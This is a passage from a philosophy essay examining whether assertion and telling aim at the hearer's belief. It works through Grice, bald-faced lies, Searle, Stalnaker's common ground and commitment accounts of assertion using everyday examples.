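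Grice dealt with these cases in the same paper. Sometimes the speaker thinks that an audience may turn up later. A council that puts up a sign reading "This bridge is dangerous" expects somebody to come along, and a diarist may expect to reread her diary in ten years. Sometimes the audience is imaginary, as when a man rehearses what he will say to his landlord. And sometimes the speaker has no audience in mind. For such cases Grice made the intention conditional. The speaker intends the utterance to be one that *would* produce the right response in a certain kind of hearer, if there were one. The kind might be as broad as "anyone who reads English" or as narrow as one particular person.

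Many diarists would be horrified to have a reader, but they can still meet Grice's condition, which requires the writer to intend that the sentence be capable of informing a reader. A woman who writes "I never loved him" can intend this while hoping that the sentence never informs anyone, and she may lock the diary in a drawer so that nobody finds it. Similarly, someone who cuts a spare key intends it to open the door for whoever has it, but may still hide it from the neighbours.

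It is harder to say whether speakers really have these conditional intentions. The Open University gives the example of someone saying to a dog, "How I wish I were just a dog like you." The speaker doesn't expect the dog to believe anything and isn't thinking of passers-by. Grice could say that she chose English words, and therefore intended something that English speakers would understand. But then her intention towards these imaginary listeners is little more than an intention to use words with their ordinary meanings, and Grice wanted to explain those meanings by speakers' intentions. Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech raises the same problem. He begins with a question, but later asserts that conscience makes cowards of us all, apparently to nobody.

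Even if the conditional analysis works, it abandons the claim that the assertions in these cases aim at being believed. If a burglar read the diary and believed none of it, the diarist, unlike the father in the tent, would have no reason to think she had failed at anything. She has an intention about a sentence but no goal about what anyone actually believes. The bridge sign is different because the council, though it has no particular reader in mind, wants whoever reads the sign to believe it.

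A speaker can also have two audiences and meet the conditions for neither. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don’t be deceived*, discuss Roy Sorensen's example of the British Ministry of Food announcing during the Second World War that carrots improve night vision. The Ministry addressed the British public but wanted to deceive German eavesdroppers. Condition (1) fails for the public, because the Ministry didn't intend them to believe the claim. It did intend the Germans to believe it, but the ruse presumably depended on their not realising that the Ministry was trying to influence them, so condition (2) fails for them. Yet the Ministry surely asserted that carrots improve night vision.

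### Bluffing and stonewalling

Some speakers assert *p* without wanting you to believe it, or even to think that they believe it, contrary to what Grice's revised version assumes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, complaining that Pavel is saying Pinsk to make him think he is going to Minsk, when Trofim knows he is going to Pinsk. If Trofim is right, Pavel is attempting a *double bluff*, which means telling someone the truth in the hope of being taken for a liar. Pavel wants Trofim to think that he isn't going to Pinsk and doesn't believe he is. So Pavel doesn't satisfy the revised condition (1), although he has told Trofim where he is going.

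This case resembles that of the countersuggestible man, who takhis acquaintance to be sincere but mistaken. Pavel, however, wants Trofim to take him to be insincere but well informed. Grice can handle the case of the countersuggestible man because the speaker there still wants to seem sincere.

Pinocchio may be easier for Grice. In one of the cases that Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, discusses, Pinocchio says something false so that his hearers will see that he is lying and work out the truth. He doesn't want them to believe what he says or to think that he believes it. But Grice could treat this in the same way as irony. If a man calls someone who has just betrayed him "a fine friend", he only makes as if to say that the person is a fine friend, and means the opposite. As Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska point out, speakers like Pinocchio also want to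 communicate something that they believe. (In a survey by Krstić and Alex Wiegmann, people judged such speakers to be lying but not to be trying to deceive anyone, so ordinary usage doesn't entirely support the comparison.)

Stonewalling can't be explained this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion points to speakers who repeat a claim with no hope of convincing the hearer. Imagine a press officer who keeps saying that the minister never met the donor, to reporters who have already printed a photograph of the meeting. He isn't being ironic, and he doesn't expect to convince them by repeating it. If section 2's constraint on hopeless intentions is right, the press officer can't intend the reporters to believe that the minister never met the donor, or even that he himself thinks so. We can suppose that the cameras are off, so he isn't hoping to convince viewers at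 home either.

### Lies that fool nobody

Philosophers call an undisguised lie of this kind a *bald-faced lie*. In Thomas Carson's standard example, a student has cheated in an exam and knows that the dean knows it. But the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess, so the student says, "I didn't cheat." Sorensen's example is Takhlef, an official minder in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, who tells a Western journalist that everything Saddam has done or will do is good. The journalist and all of Takhlef's superiors in the ministry know that he is lying, and they all know that the others know.

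Carson also describes a witness to a murder who testifies that he didn't see the defendant do it, because he is afraid that the defendant will kill him. The witness only needs to give the false testimony to protect himself, so he would have no reason to try harder if the jurors looked doubtful. If they do believe him, Carson regards the deception as an unintended side effect. The witness therefore resembles the hospital clerk in section 1, who foresaw a belief without aiming at it.

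Carson defines lying in terms of *warranting* the truth of a statement, which roughly means guaranteeing it, and he says that a speaker who does this normally invites others to believe the statement. A review of his book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of how the witness can invite the jury to believe something without intending them to believe it. This doesn't seem very puzzling, since people can invite relatives to a wedding while hoping that they won't come.

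If these speakers are asserting things, then assertion doesn't require that the speaker aim to be believed. Harris (2020), in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, defends Grice's analysis by denying that they are all doing the same thing. On his view, some are irrationally trying to deceive, such as a child who insists that he didn't hit his sister when his parents have just watched him do it. Harris holds that it's irrational to intend something you believe is impossible, but that people still do it, as when they shout "Start, damn you!" at a car.

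Harris thinks other speakers are communicating indirectly. Bob has promised to mow the lawn at two o'clock, and at five past two he is still playing a video game. When Ann asks the time, he says it's about a quarter to two. Both can see that this is false. Harris suggests that Bob only makes as if to say it, and means that he isn't going to mow the lawn yet.

Harris's third group consists of conventional acts, which work by satisfying the rules of an institution and don't need to change anyone's mind. His example is Frank Pentangeli in *The Godfather Part II*, who has signed a statement against his former boss and then denies it all before a Senate committee. Nobody believes the denial, and Harris thinks giving testimony is a different kind of act from asserting. He asks us to imagine a witness who tells the same people everything on the courthouse steps just before going in. The purpose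 of the testimony would still be to put the information on the record. The cheating student might be doing much the same thing by saying the words that the dean's policy requires.

Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska reply that testimony can be both an assertion and a move in a legal procedure. Lawyers challenge what witnesses say, and courts convict witnesses of perjury for it. Ann could also tell Bob, "You know that's not true," which would be a sensible answer if he had asserted that it was a quarter to two. The same answer to an ironic remark would show that she had misunderstood it. This seems right, because when the dean tells the student that they both know it's false, he has understood her.

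Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska argue that the student and Pentangeli do intend to deceive. The student is trying to deceive the university, which the dean represents, rather than the dean himself, and Pentangeli is trying to deceive the court. They cite surveys in which people judged typical bald-faced lies to be both lies and deceptive. But it's unclear what it means here for an institution to be deceived. The dean decides the case, and he isn't fooled. If the university "believes" the student only in the sense that it treats her as innocent for disciplinary purposes, then she is aiming at an official decision, not a belief.

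Andreas Stokke, whose work Harris is answering, says that the student wants to add her innocence to the *common ground*, which is what the parties to a conversation accept for its purposes, whether or not they believe it. Harris objects that she can get what she wants, which is to avoid punishment, even if the dean doesn't accept her claim for the sake of the conversation. He might reply, "That's false and you and I both know it," and then let her go because she hasn't confessed.

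Harris also argues that "assertion" is a technical term, so ordinary judgements about these cases shouldn't carry much weight. He uses it for the act that Grice's analysis describes, which he thinks is important to a theory of communication. He may well be right about that, but if assertion aims at belief because Harris defines it that way, we can't assume that everyone who answers a question is asserting something in his sense. The cheating student, for example, answers the dean but may not be asserting anything in that sense.

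### What happens to the four-step argument

If Grice's revised version is correct, step 2 has to change, because telling someone that *p* is then intending them to think that you think that *p*. Someone who gives useful answers would still aim to produce a belief, as step 3 requires, but it would be a belief about the speaker.

This affects step 4. The patient in section 1 ignored any statement containing "probably", so a doctor who wanted her to believe that her mole was harmless had a reason to leave the word out. A doctor who only wants her to know what he thinks has a reason to keep it, since she would misunderstand his opinion without it. If she ignores him, he might try "forty-nine times out of fifty" instead.

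But this depends on the doctor wanting her to have an accurate idea of his opinion. The revised conditions don't require that, since liars have to satisfy them too. An examinee hesitating between 1815 and 1816 has good reason to say "1815" firmly, because he wants the examiner to think he knows. The crime boss has a reason to sound relaxed about informants. A speaker who wants the hearer to think he believes something can still choose his words for their effect on the hearer, as stated in step 4.

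The revised version also keeps the original aim for protreptic utterances, and most everyday answers seem to be protreptic. When a passenger asks a guard when the last train leaves, the guard normally wants the passenger to believe the answer. Unlike the guard, the examinee and the cheating student aren't trying to let anyone know anything, so they haven't told anybody anything in section 1's sense of "telling". Their cases count against the claim that every *assertion* aims at belief, but step 2 might still be true of telling.

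For step 1 to hold, every useful answer must then be a case of telling in this narrow sense, which is doubtful. Suppose a surgeon asks a second radiologist whether a scan shows a fracture, and he says that it doesn't. He wants her to know what he thinks so that she can weigh it against the first radiologist's opinion. His answer is useful to her even though he doesn't mind which of them she ends up believing and wouldn't rephrase it to win her over.

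## Being understood instead of being believed

If the surgeon mishears the second radiologist and thinks he has found a fracture, he will correct her, because she hasn't understood his opinion. If she understands him but still sides with the first radiologist, he has no reason to repeat himself. The American philosopher John Searle thought that a speaker who means something by their words must aim to be understood but need not aim to be believed.

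### Searle's objection to Grice

Searle objected in *Speech Acts* (1969) that Grice explains meaning by the wrong kind of effect. Belief is a perlocutionary effect, and a speaker can mean something without trying to produce one. A woman who says "hello" to a colleague means it, but she needn't want him to believe or do anything as a result.

A speaker can also mean a statement without caring whether anyone believes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a railway employee who reads out over a loudspeaker that the next London train departs at 4 pm. She may not care whether any passenger believes her, since she is only doing her job. Yet it would be odd to conclude that she didn't mean that the train departs at 4 pm.

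Searle therefore made understanding, rather than belief, the effect that the speaker intends to produce in the hearer. Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, quote his claim that this effect consists "simply in the hearer understanding the utterance". He kept Grice's idea that the speaker intends to achieve the effect by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention, but on his account recognition is enough to achieve it. If a speaker says that the train leaves at four, Grice's hearer has to recognise that the speaker wants him to believe it and then decide whether to believe it, whereas Searle's hearer only has to recognise that the speaker is claiming it.

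Bach and Harnish hold that a communicative intention is distinctive because the hearer fulfils it just by recognising it. On their account, the hearer already presumes that anyone who speaks to him has *some* intention for him to identify, and he works out which one from the words and the circumstances. The recognition therefore doesn't have to cause itself, which they agree would be a miracle. Similarly, players in a game of charades know from the start that the woman waving her arms has a film in mind and wants them to identify it, and her intention is fulfilled once they do.

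Searle also thought that Grice had left out the language. Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, imagines an American soldier whom Italian troops have captured during the Second World War. He wants them to believe that he is a German officer, but the only German he knows is a line from a poem he learned at school, which asks whether you know the land where the lemon trees bloom. He recites it, hoping that they know even less German than he does. He intends them to believe that he is a German officer because they recognise that he intends this, but he doesn't mean by the line that he is a German officer. So Searle added that a speaker who is using words literally intends the hearer to recognise what he is doing through knowing the rules for those words. (For assertion, Searle's rule makes the utterance count as a commitment to things being as the speaker says, which is the subject of section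 5.)

### Expressing an intention without having it

Bach and Harnish agree with Searle that a speaker can succeed in asserting something without anyone believing it. They still mention the hearer's belief in their definition of assertion, though in an unusual place. On their definition, a speaker S asserts that *p* to a hearer H if and only if S expresses:

1. the belief that *p*;
2. the intention that H believe *p*.

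To "express" an attitude, in the technical sense used here, is to intend openly, in Grice's way, that the hearer take your utterance as a reason to think you have the attitude. A seller who says that the roof was repaired last year gives the buyer a reason to think that he believes it and that he intends the buyer to believe it. He can express both attitudes whether or not he has them.

Liars express beliefs they don't have, and speakers can also express intentions they don't have. Suppose an estate agent has to tell buyers that a house has flooded twice. She tells a couple so in plain words, but hopes they will put it down to excessive caution and not believe it. Her words give them a reason to think she wants them to believe it, so she has expressed that intention, even though she doesn't have it. On Grice's 1957 analysis, she hasn't meant that the house flooded. On Bach and Harnish's definition,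 she has asserted it. That seems right, and the couple would get little sympathy if they later complained that nobody had told them.

Bach and Harnish think that speakers who express such an intention usually have it, with some exceptions. A speaker who knows that the hearer will never change his mind expresses only a *wish* that he would, so condition (2) has to be a little looser than it looks. They also imagine a man with alcohol on his breath and an empty bottle at his feet who says that he hasn't been drinking. This is a bald-faced lie, and he can't reasonably intend his hearer to believe him or even to think him sincere. They hold that he is still making a statement because "even when defeated, a reason is a reason," and his words remain a reason to think that he believes what he says, although the bottle outweighs them.

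This would cover the cheating student and the press officer from section 3, but it may require too much. The drinker would have denied drinking in any case, so it's unclear that his denial is even a weak reason to think that he believes it. A hearer who considers him a habitual liar might understand him perfectly and still not take his words as a reason, as he intended her to. Pavel, on the train from Moscow, is a worse problem. If he is attempting a double bluff, he wants Trofim to treat "Pinsk" as a reason to think that he believes something else. Bach and Harnish could reply that Trofim has to see which belief Pavel is presenting as his own before he can discount it. That's true, but then Pavel only needs Trofim to see which belief that is.

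The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the definition requires speakers to be very sophisticated. A three-year-old who says that the dog is in the garden probably has no intentions about anyone's reasons. Bernard Williams avoided this problem by defining sincere and insincere assertions differently. In his account, a sincere assertion simply expresses a belief directly, and only an insincere speaker has to intend the hearer to think he holds the belief. This fits the child, but the condition for insincere assertion doesn't fit Pavel or the press officer.

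### Accepting without believing

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker starts from the common ground of a conversation, which is what the people in it treat as settled. His model uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be.

Suppose Nadia and Tom are planning a day out on an island. They don't know whether the ferry is running or whether the island's only café is open. If we ignore everything else, that leaves four possible worlds.

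| World | Ferry | Café | After Tom accepts "The ferry is running" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running | Open | Stays |
| 2 | Running | Closed | Stays |
| 3 | Not running | Open | Goes |
| 4 | Not running | Closed | Goes |

Stalnaker calls the worlds that are still open possibilities the *context set*. At first it contains all four. Nadia looks at her phone and says, "The ferry is running." If Tom accepts this, worlds 3 and 4 drop out, and they go on planning with worlds 1 and 2. They still don't know whether to take sandwiches. Stalnaker says, in a passage quoted in Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion*, that an assertion reduces the context set in this way "provided that there are no objections". If Tom says, "Not on Sundays, it isn't," all four worlds stay in the set.

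Stalnaker also requires an assertion to be true in some of the live worlds but not in all of them. Nadia would remove neither of the two remaining worlds if she repeated her remark, and she would remove both if she now said that the ferry wasn't running.

Tom can accept Nadia's remark without believing it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines accepting something as treating it as true for some reason and ignoring, at least temporarily, the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is that you believe it, but people also presume a defendant innocent, plan for emergencies that may never happen, or grant a point for the sake of argument. Something is common ground when everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Tom might think Nadia's timetable is out of date but go along with her to avoid an argument.

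In Stalnaker's own example, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man has Perrier in his glass. But Alice only mentioned the drink to pick the man out, so Bob lets the description pass, and they both treat the drink as a martini for the rest of the conversation. Stalnaker points out that they could do this even if both knew that it was water, and each knew that the other knew.

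The confessing child from section 3 fits this model better than he fitted Grice's. His mother already knows what he did, but they can't treat it as settled between them until he admits it. Stalnaker allows that two people can both believe something, and know that they both do, without its being common ground, because one of them won't acknowledge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) objects that this contradicts his definition, since he counts believing as one way of accepting. Stalnaker could perhaps reply that a belief counts as acceptance only if the believer is willing to rely on it in the conversation.

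Stalnaker's model doesn't by itself distinguish assertions from other utterances. If Nadia had said "Suppose the ferry is running" and Tom had gone along with it, the same two worlds would have dropped out. Yet if the ferry turns out not to be running, Tom can complain that Nadia said it was, whereas he would have no complaint if she had only asked him to suppose it. The table doesn't show that difference, and several philosophers, including Stokke, have tried to add something to the model that would. Promises raise the same difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barney promises Betty that he will mow the lawn. The natural way to model this is to remove the worlds in which he doesn't mow it, but one would model a prediction that he will mow it in the same way.

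### Accounts that ask nothing of the hearer

Some accounts of assertion leave out any effect the speaker intends to have on the hearer. The philosophers Max Black and Donald Davidson suggested that someone who asserts *p* *represents herself* as believing *p*. Peter Unger and Michael Slote made the stronger suggestion that she represents herself as *knowing* it. Both suggestions seem to fit the diarist, the press officer and Pavel, because neither depends on what they hope anyone will conclude.

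The usual evidence that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it is a puzzle G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true of somebody who hasn't looked out of the window, yet it sounds absurd as an assertion. If asserting the first half represents the speaker as believing that it is raining, the second half denies that belief.

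It's hard to say what "represent" means here, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who says "There are black swans" is talking about swans and not claiming to believe anything, so representing yourself as a believer must be less than saying that you are one. It must also be more than acting, because an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage represents himself as believing it, in a sense, without inviting the audience to think he really does. We could say that an asserter, unlike an actor, does invite her listeners to think she believes what she says, but then the account depends on the hearer again.

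Peter Pagin's account gives the hearer's belief a role without making it anyone's aim. He holds that an assertion is an utterance that is *prima facie informative*, where an utterance is informative if the speaker makes it partly because it is true. This means that the speaker believes the sentence strongly enough and says it partly for that reason. The hearer takes it as informative if he responds by becoming more confident of what she said and ends up thinking it more likely than not. If Tom thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the ferry was running, and Nadia's remark raises this to 90 per cent, he has taken it as informative.

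"Prima facie" means only that speakers and hearers normally behave in these ways when somebody utters a declarative sentence with the usual intonation. A particular speaker may be lying, and her hearer may distrust her or may already have been almost certain of what she says, but on Pagin's account she has still made an assertion. So the press officer's denial is an assertion because of what people normally do with remarks that look like his. Like the comparison with wings in section 1, this leaves open what a particular speaker is aiming at.

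### The targets in order

The accounts so far describe five aims a speaker could have. The table orders them from the one that requires most of the hearer to the one that requires nothing, with Nadia's remark that the ferry is running as the example.

| What the speaker has to aim at | Account | Nadia has failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that *p* | Grice in 1957 | Tom doubts that the ferry is running |
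| Belief about the speaker | Grice in 1969 | Tom doubts that she thinks so |
| Acceptance of *p* | Common ground | Tom refuses to plan on it |
| Understanding | Searle's replacement | Tom thinks she was asking a question |
| Nothing in the hearer | Self-representation, informativeness | No response of Tom's counts as failure |

Bach and Harnish belong with Searle, although their speaker also intends the hearer to take the utterance as a reason. The order is approximate in the middle, because Tom might accept that the ferry is running while suspecting that Nadia made it up, or be sure that she believes it and still refuse to plan on it. Acceptance ranks lower because it can be temporary and needn't change what he thinks about anything, including Nadia.

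### Reasons to shade the truth

Step 4 of the argument was that a speaker who aims at belief has a reason to choose words according to whether they will be believed. A speaker who aims at acceptance has a similar reason to say whatever people will accept without objecting. Suppose a committee chair wants a cost recorded in the minutes. The estimate is £2.3 million, but she says "about two million" because the exact figure would start an argument and nobody will question a round one. She can do this without caring what anyone in the room believes about the cost.

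The doctor in section 3 who wanted his patient to know what he thought of her mole had a reason to keep the word "probably". A doctor who wants only to be understood has the same reason, and he needn't care whether she thinks he is sincere. He still has reason to adapt to her by speaking up, avoiding Latin and checking that she has followed, but whether she is inclined to agree with him makes no difference to what he says.

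This works only if the doctor decides what to tell the patient before he considers what she will find easy to understand. If he only wants her to understand whatever he says about the mole, he has a reason to say something simple, and "It's harmless" is simpler than a remark about one mole in fifty. Teachers and journalists must often be tempted to simplify like this, and they can do so without caring whether anyone believes what they say. A liar wants to be understood as much as the doctor does, so wanting to be understood doesn't make a speaker honest.

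One could reply that nobody wants to be understood for its own sake. Bach and Harnish more or less agree, saying that people generally speak primarily to produce some perlocutionary effect. Stalnaker says that in a simple exchange of information, people speak to get others to know things they didn't know before. So Searle may only have moved the belief aim from the definition of speaking to the speaker's motives. If the doctor wants his patient to understand him so that she will believe him and stop worrying, he again has his reason to drop "probably".

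This reply is right about many speakers, but it shows only that speakers have some further purpose. The railway announcer wants to do her job, the frightened witness wants to stay alive, and the second radiologist wants the surgeon to have another opinion to weigh. All three can succeed without anyone believing them. According to Step 2, the aim of being believed is part of telling itself. If Searle is right, speakers who have that aim have it for some other reason.

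The reply has more force against telling than against assertion, because telling is asserting something in order to let a hearer *know* it, and nobody can know a thing without believing it. But a speaker can let someone know something without minding whether they take it in. A man who leaves his door unlocked to let a neighbour in may be happy for her to stay at home. Similarly, the radiologist gives the surgeon his opinion and leaves her to decide what to do with it. A doctor could take the same attitude to his patients, though most of them would probably want him to care more whether they took in what he said.

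## Assertion as taking on a commitment

Suppose the second radiologist was wrong and the scan did show a fracture. The surgeon can ask him why he told her it didn't, even if she never believed him. Some philosophers think this responsibility for what he said is what makes it an assertion. On their view, a speaker who asserts something takes on a *commitment* to it, whatever anyone comes to believe.

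Commitment theorists disagree about what the commitment involves. On one version, the speaker is open to blame if the claim is false. On another, the speaker has to defend the claim or withdraw it when somebody challenges it, and in the meantime others may repeat it on the speaker's authority.

### Answering for a falsehood

Peirce modeled assertion on the affidavit, in which someone swears before a magistrate that something is so, knowing that he will suffer for it if it isn't. Peirce thought that everyday assertions work the same way, although the penalties aren't written down. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, reports that for Peirce the usual penalty is damage to the speaker's reputation for telling the truth.

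For the American philosopher William Alston, the liability is that other people may rightly blame a speaker if what he asserts is false, and the speaker knows this when he speaks. They don't have to blame him, and sometimes they can't. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, compares people who make false claims anonymously with a chef who spits in an annoying customer's soup, sure that the customer will never notice. Nobody will criticise the chef, but anyone who caught him would be entitled to. Readers who found out who had written a false comment on a website could likewise fairly blame the writer.

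Marsili treats excuses similarly. A medieval scholar who said that the Sun goes round the Earth had good reasons for saying so, so it would be unfair to blame him. But he needs an excuse only because he was answerable for the claim.

Liability helps explain why hearers can learn from assertions. People don't usually risk their reputations on claims they don't believe, so when someone takes that risk, it is some evidence that the claim is true. The hearer has this evidence whether or not the speaker wanted to convince anybody.

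It is less clear that liability explains why speakers owe each other reasons. Shapiro imagines a detective who declares that he'll eat his hat if Smith isn't guilty. If a colleague asks for evidence, the detective can reply, "Just wait and you'll see." He has accepted a penalty for being wrong, but he hasn't obviously agreed to give reasons. If he had said flatly that Smith was guilty, the same reply would sound evasive.

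### How responsibility moves

According to the American philosopher Robert Brandom, a speaker who asserts something gives other people a licence to repeat it and draw conclusions from it, and takes on a duty to justify it if someone challenges it. On John MacFarlane's similar account, the speaker must respond to an appropriate challenge by providing adequate grounds or pass that duty to the person she is relying on, and she can escape it only by withdrawing the claim.

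Suppose Ruth tells Sam that the footbridge at Elm Mill is open, and Sam tells his sister Jo. When Jo asks how he knows, he says that Ruth told him. This is a proper defence, because Ruth's assertion entitled him to repeat it, and Jo can now ask Ruth how she knows. Ruth can't refer Jo to anyone else, since nobody told Ruth about the bridge, so she says that she walked across it this morning. She could instead have argued from something else she knew, for example that the mill café has customers and the footbridge is the only way to reach it.

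Jo replies that the council closed the bridge at noon. Ruth's walk is no longer enough to support her claim, so she needs better grounds or an answer to Jo. She might point out that Jo has been reading last year's notice. If she has neither, she should withdraw the claim. She then no longer has to defend it, but Sam can't cite her in its defence any more. If he goes on saying that the bridge is open, he needs grounds of his own.

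A speaker can still face consequences after withdrawing a claim. If Sam has already walked two miles to a closed bridge, he can reasonably complain to Ruth. And if she often makes careless claims and withdraws them as soon as anyone objects, people will stop accepting "Ruth told me" as a defence. Shapiro thinks Brandom's account can explain liability in this way, since speakers who fail to defend their claims can expect to lose some of their authority.

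Brandom wouldn't count Jo's first question as a challenge, because he thinks a challenge has to be an assertion that conflicts with the original one. Cull (2019), in *When Alston Met Brandom*, prefers a wider view. If a man says the moon is made of cheese, "Are you sure?" and "Prove it!" are challenges as much as "No, it isn't." This seems closer to how people talk, because people don't usually think they can ignore "How do you know?" just because the person asking hasn't taken a side.

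Marsili argues that a speaker can be liable for a claim's being false without having a duty to defend it, or have the duty without the liability, and that assertion requires both. Someone who agrees to argue, like Jonathan Swift, that it is commendable to eat children has to answer objections, but nobody may blame him for the thesis's being false. In Marsili's example of liability without a duty to defend, a man at a dinner for colleagues says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together. If someone asks how he knows, he can say that he was only guessing. But he never invited one of them, and he had begged the other to stay at the office and do some paperwork for him, so his colleagues can blame him when they find out. This second case is less persuasive, because they would be blaming him for malice and would probably forgive an honest guesser who was wrong.

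### Searle's rule and Geurts's commitments

Searle combined commitment with his view that speakers aim to be understood. He gave five rules for assertion. The first requires the speaker to express a proposition. The next three require that the speaker has evidence for it, that it isn't already obvious to both parties that the hearer knows it, and that the speaker believes it. Speakers can break these three rules and still assert something, as liars do when they assert what they don't believe.

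Under the fifth rule, which defines assertion, the utterance "counts as an undertaking" that the proposition represents how things actually are. Searle calls this a *constitutive* rule and compares it with the rule of chess that defines checkmate. Without that rule, players wouldn't be playing chess at all, whereas a player who leaves her king exposed is still playing chess, only badly. None of the five rules mentions what the hearer ends up believing. If Searle is right, the hearer has to understand that the speaker has given this undertaking.

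Bart Geurts goes further and analyses all speech acts as ways of taking on commitments. People need to coordinate, and they can plan around each other more easily if they can hold each other to what they have said. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, sets out the view before criticising it. For Geurts, a commitment relates two people and a proposition. C(Ruth, Sam, *p*) means that Ruth is committed to Sam to act consistently with *p*. Sam may then act on *p* himself, and hold Ruth responsible if *p* turns out to be false.

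When Ruth successfully tells Sam that the bridge is open, two of the resulting commitments are:

- C(Ruth, Sam, *p*)
- C(Sam, Ruth, C(Ruth, Sam, *p*))

The second is Sam's acceptance of what Ruth has done. It commits him to treating her as committed, but it doesn't require him to believe that the bridge is open. Geurts holds that a belief is, at least in part, a commitment to oneself, so Sam's belief would be C(Sam, Sam, *p*), which isn't on the list.

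Harris objects that Geurts makes uptake necessary for performing a speech act, so a speaker nobody understands hasn't performed one. On that view, Bill, who announced to an empty room that the station was closed, wouldn't have asserted anything. Brandom's account can allow that he did, because the licence and the duty to defend extend to anyone who learns what a speaker has said. If a recording of Bill turned up, whoever played it could ask him how he knew.

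### Standing by a claim that nobody will believe

A nurse tells a hospital panel that she saw a famous surgeon drinking before an operation. She has no witnesses, the surgeon denies it, and she is certain the panel will believe him. She makes her statement anyway so that it will be on file if someone else complains. If section 2's constraint on hopeless intentions is right, she can't intend the panel to believe her. But she has surely asserted that the surgeon was drinking, and commitment accounts explain why. The panel can ask her for details, and she deserves blame if she has made the story up.

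The same explanation covers the two speakers in section 3 who posed a problem for Grice. Reporters can ask the press officer what grounds he has for his denial, and blame him if the minister did meet the donor. Trofim could complain if Pavel had said he was going to Pinsk and then gone to Minsk. Neither complaint depends on what the speaker hoped anyone would believe.

Cull's own example is a footballer whose team is 4–0 down with five minutes to play. He says, "We have a chance to win here," although he and his team-mates all know he doesn't believe it. This seems a weaker case, because no team-mate would ask him for his grounds afterwards or blame him for being wrong. He may only have been encouraging them.

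Even when the panel challenges her, the nurse need not aim to be believed. Giving reasons looks like trying to convince people, but her duty is to give good enough reasons, and Marsili judges an answer by the standards of evidence that the participants in the conversation currently accept. If she produces a dated photograph and the chair stubbornly refuses to believe her, she has still defended her claim. If she has no reasons to offer, she hasn't defended it, even if the chair believes her because he has always disliked the surgeon.

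Some speakers may be unable to aim at belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Character* describes Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin's argument about autistic speakers who have a verbal mental age of at least eleven but fail false-belief tests, which check whether someone can distinguish what a person believes from what is true. Glüer and Pagin argue that these speakers don't understand what believing is, so they can't intend anyone to believe anything, yet they plainly make assertions. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, raise a related puzzle about young children, who start communicating before they seem capable of the complex reasoning about other minds that Grice's account requires.

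Harris replies that children who fail the verbal tests often pass newer ones that don't involve speech, and that even infants show some signs of understanding other minds. Children may therefore fail a verbal test because it is difficult, not because they lack the idea of belief. He also points out that people who have trouble understanding other minds tend to have trouble communicating. Researchers haven't settled how to interpret the tests, so the nurse is probably better evidence against the belief aim, since she understands what it would be for the panel to believe her.

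### Peirce's effort to convince

Peirce himself did not think that assertion could do without a belief aim. He wrote that every assertion involves "an effort to make the intended interpreter believe" what the speaker asserts. On this view, the speaker takes on responsibility in order to give the hearer a reason for belief. If lying cost speakers nothing, Peirce thought, their words would give hearers no such reason. (*Peirce's Theories of Assertion* finds three theories in his work after 1902, only one of which is about responsibility, so he may not have had one settled definition.)

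Peirce distinguished assertions from bets partly by the asserter's effort to convince. A woman who bets that a horse will win accepts a loss if it doesn't, but betting doesn't amount to asserting that it will win. According to Peirce, she wants the other person to take responsibility for the opposite claim, whereas an asserter wants to give the hearer a reason to believe what is asserted.

Shapiro shows how a liability account could distinguish asserting from betting without mentioning anyone's wish to convince. A piece of paper is an affidavit because of the legal institution it belongs to. Similarly, an utterance could be an assertion because it belongs to a social practice whose function is to help people communicate truths by letting speakers accept liability for what they say. Betting doesn't have that function. As with the wings in section 1, the practice can have a function even when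 a particular speaker has a different aim. The nurse, for example, can use it just to put something on file.

### Is an invitation to trust an attempt to be believed?

Moran's and Hinchman's views of telling, introduced in section 1, are called *assurance accounts* because on both, the speaker assures the hearer that something is true. Hinchman's invitation to trust looks very like an attempt to be believed, since trusting someone who tells you the time normally involves believing her.

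But people can issue invitations without wanting anyone to accept, like the wedding invitations in section 3, and Hinchman's speaker need only intend the hearer to gain an entitlement to believe. Cull compares the licence in Brandom's account to a theatre ticket. The comparison also suits Hinchman's entitlement, because you can give a friend a ticket and leave her to decide whether to see the play. (There is one difference. Brandom's licence is available to anyone who learns what the speaker said, including an eavesdropper, but only the person addressed has received Hinchman's invitation.)

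The woman in section 1 who told a man that it was noon could feel slighted if he ignored her for no reason, but she would have no complaint if he had just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post. He doesn't believe her in either case, so whether she has a complaint depends on why he refused to take her word. Her feeling slighted therefore need not show that she wanted him to believe her. A host can be hurt in the same way when a neighbour turns down dinner because he thinks her kitchen is dirty, even if she was rather hoping for an evening alone.

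An invitation to trust therefore isn't in itself an attempt to be believed, and it gives a speaker different reasons for choosing words than such an attempt would. A doctor who wants to entitle his patient to believe him can't do so by saying that her mole is harmless when he knows only that it probably is. If she ignores anything containing "probably", she will ignore his invitation, but if he left the word out, he would be offering her an entitlement that he can't give. A dishonest doctor might still leave it out, because he would be satisfied if she only thought that she could rely on him.

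### Committing oneself without asserting

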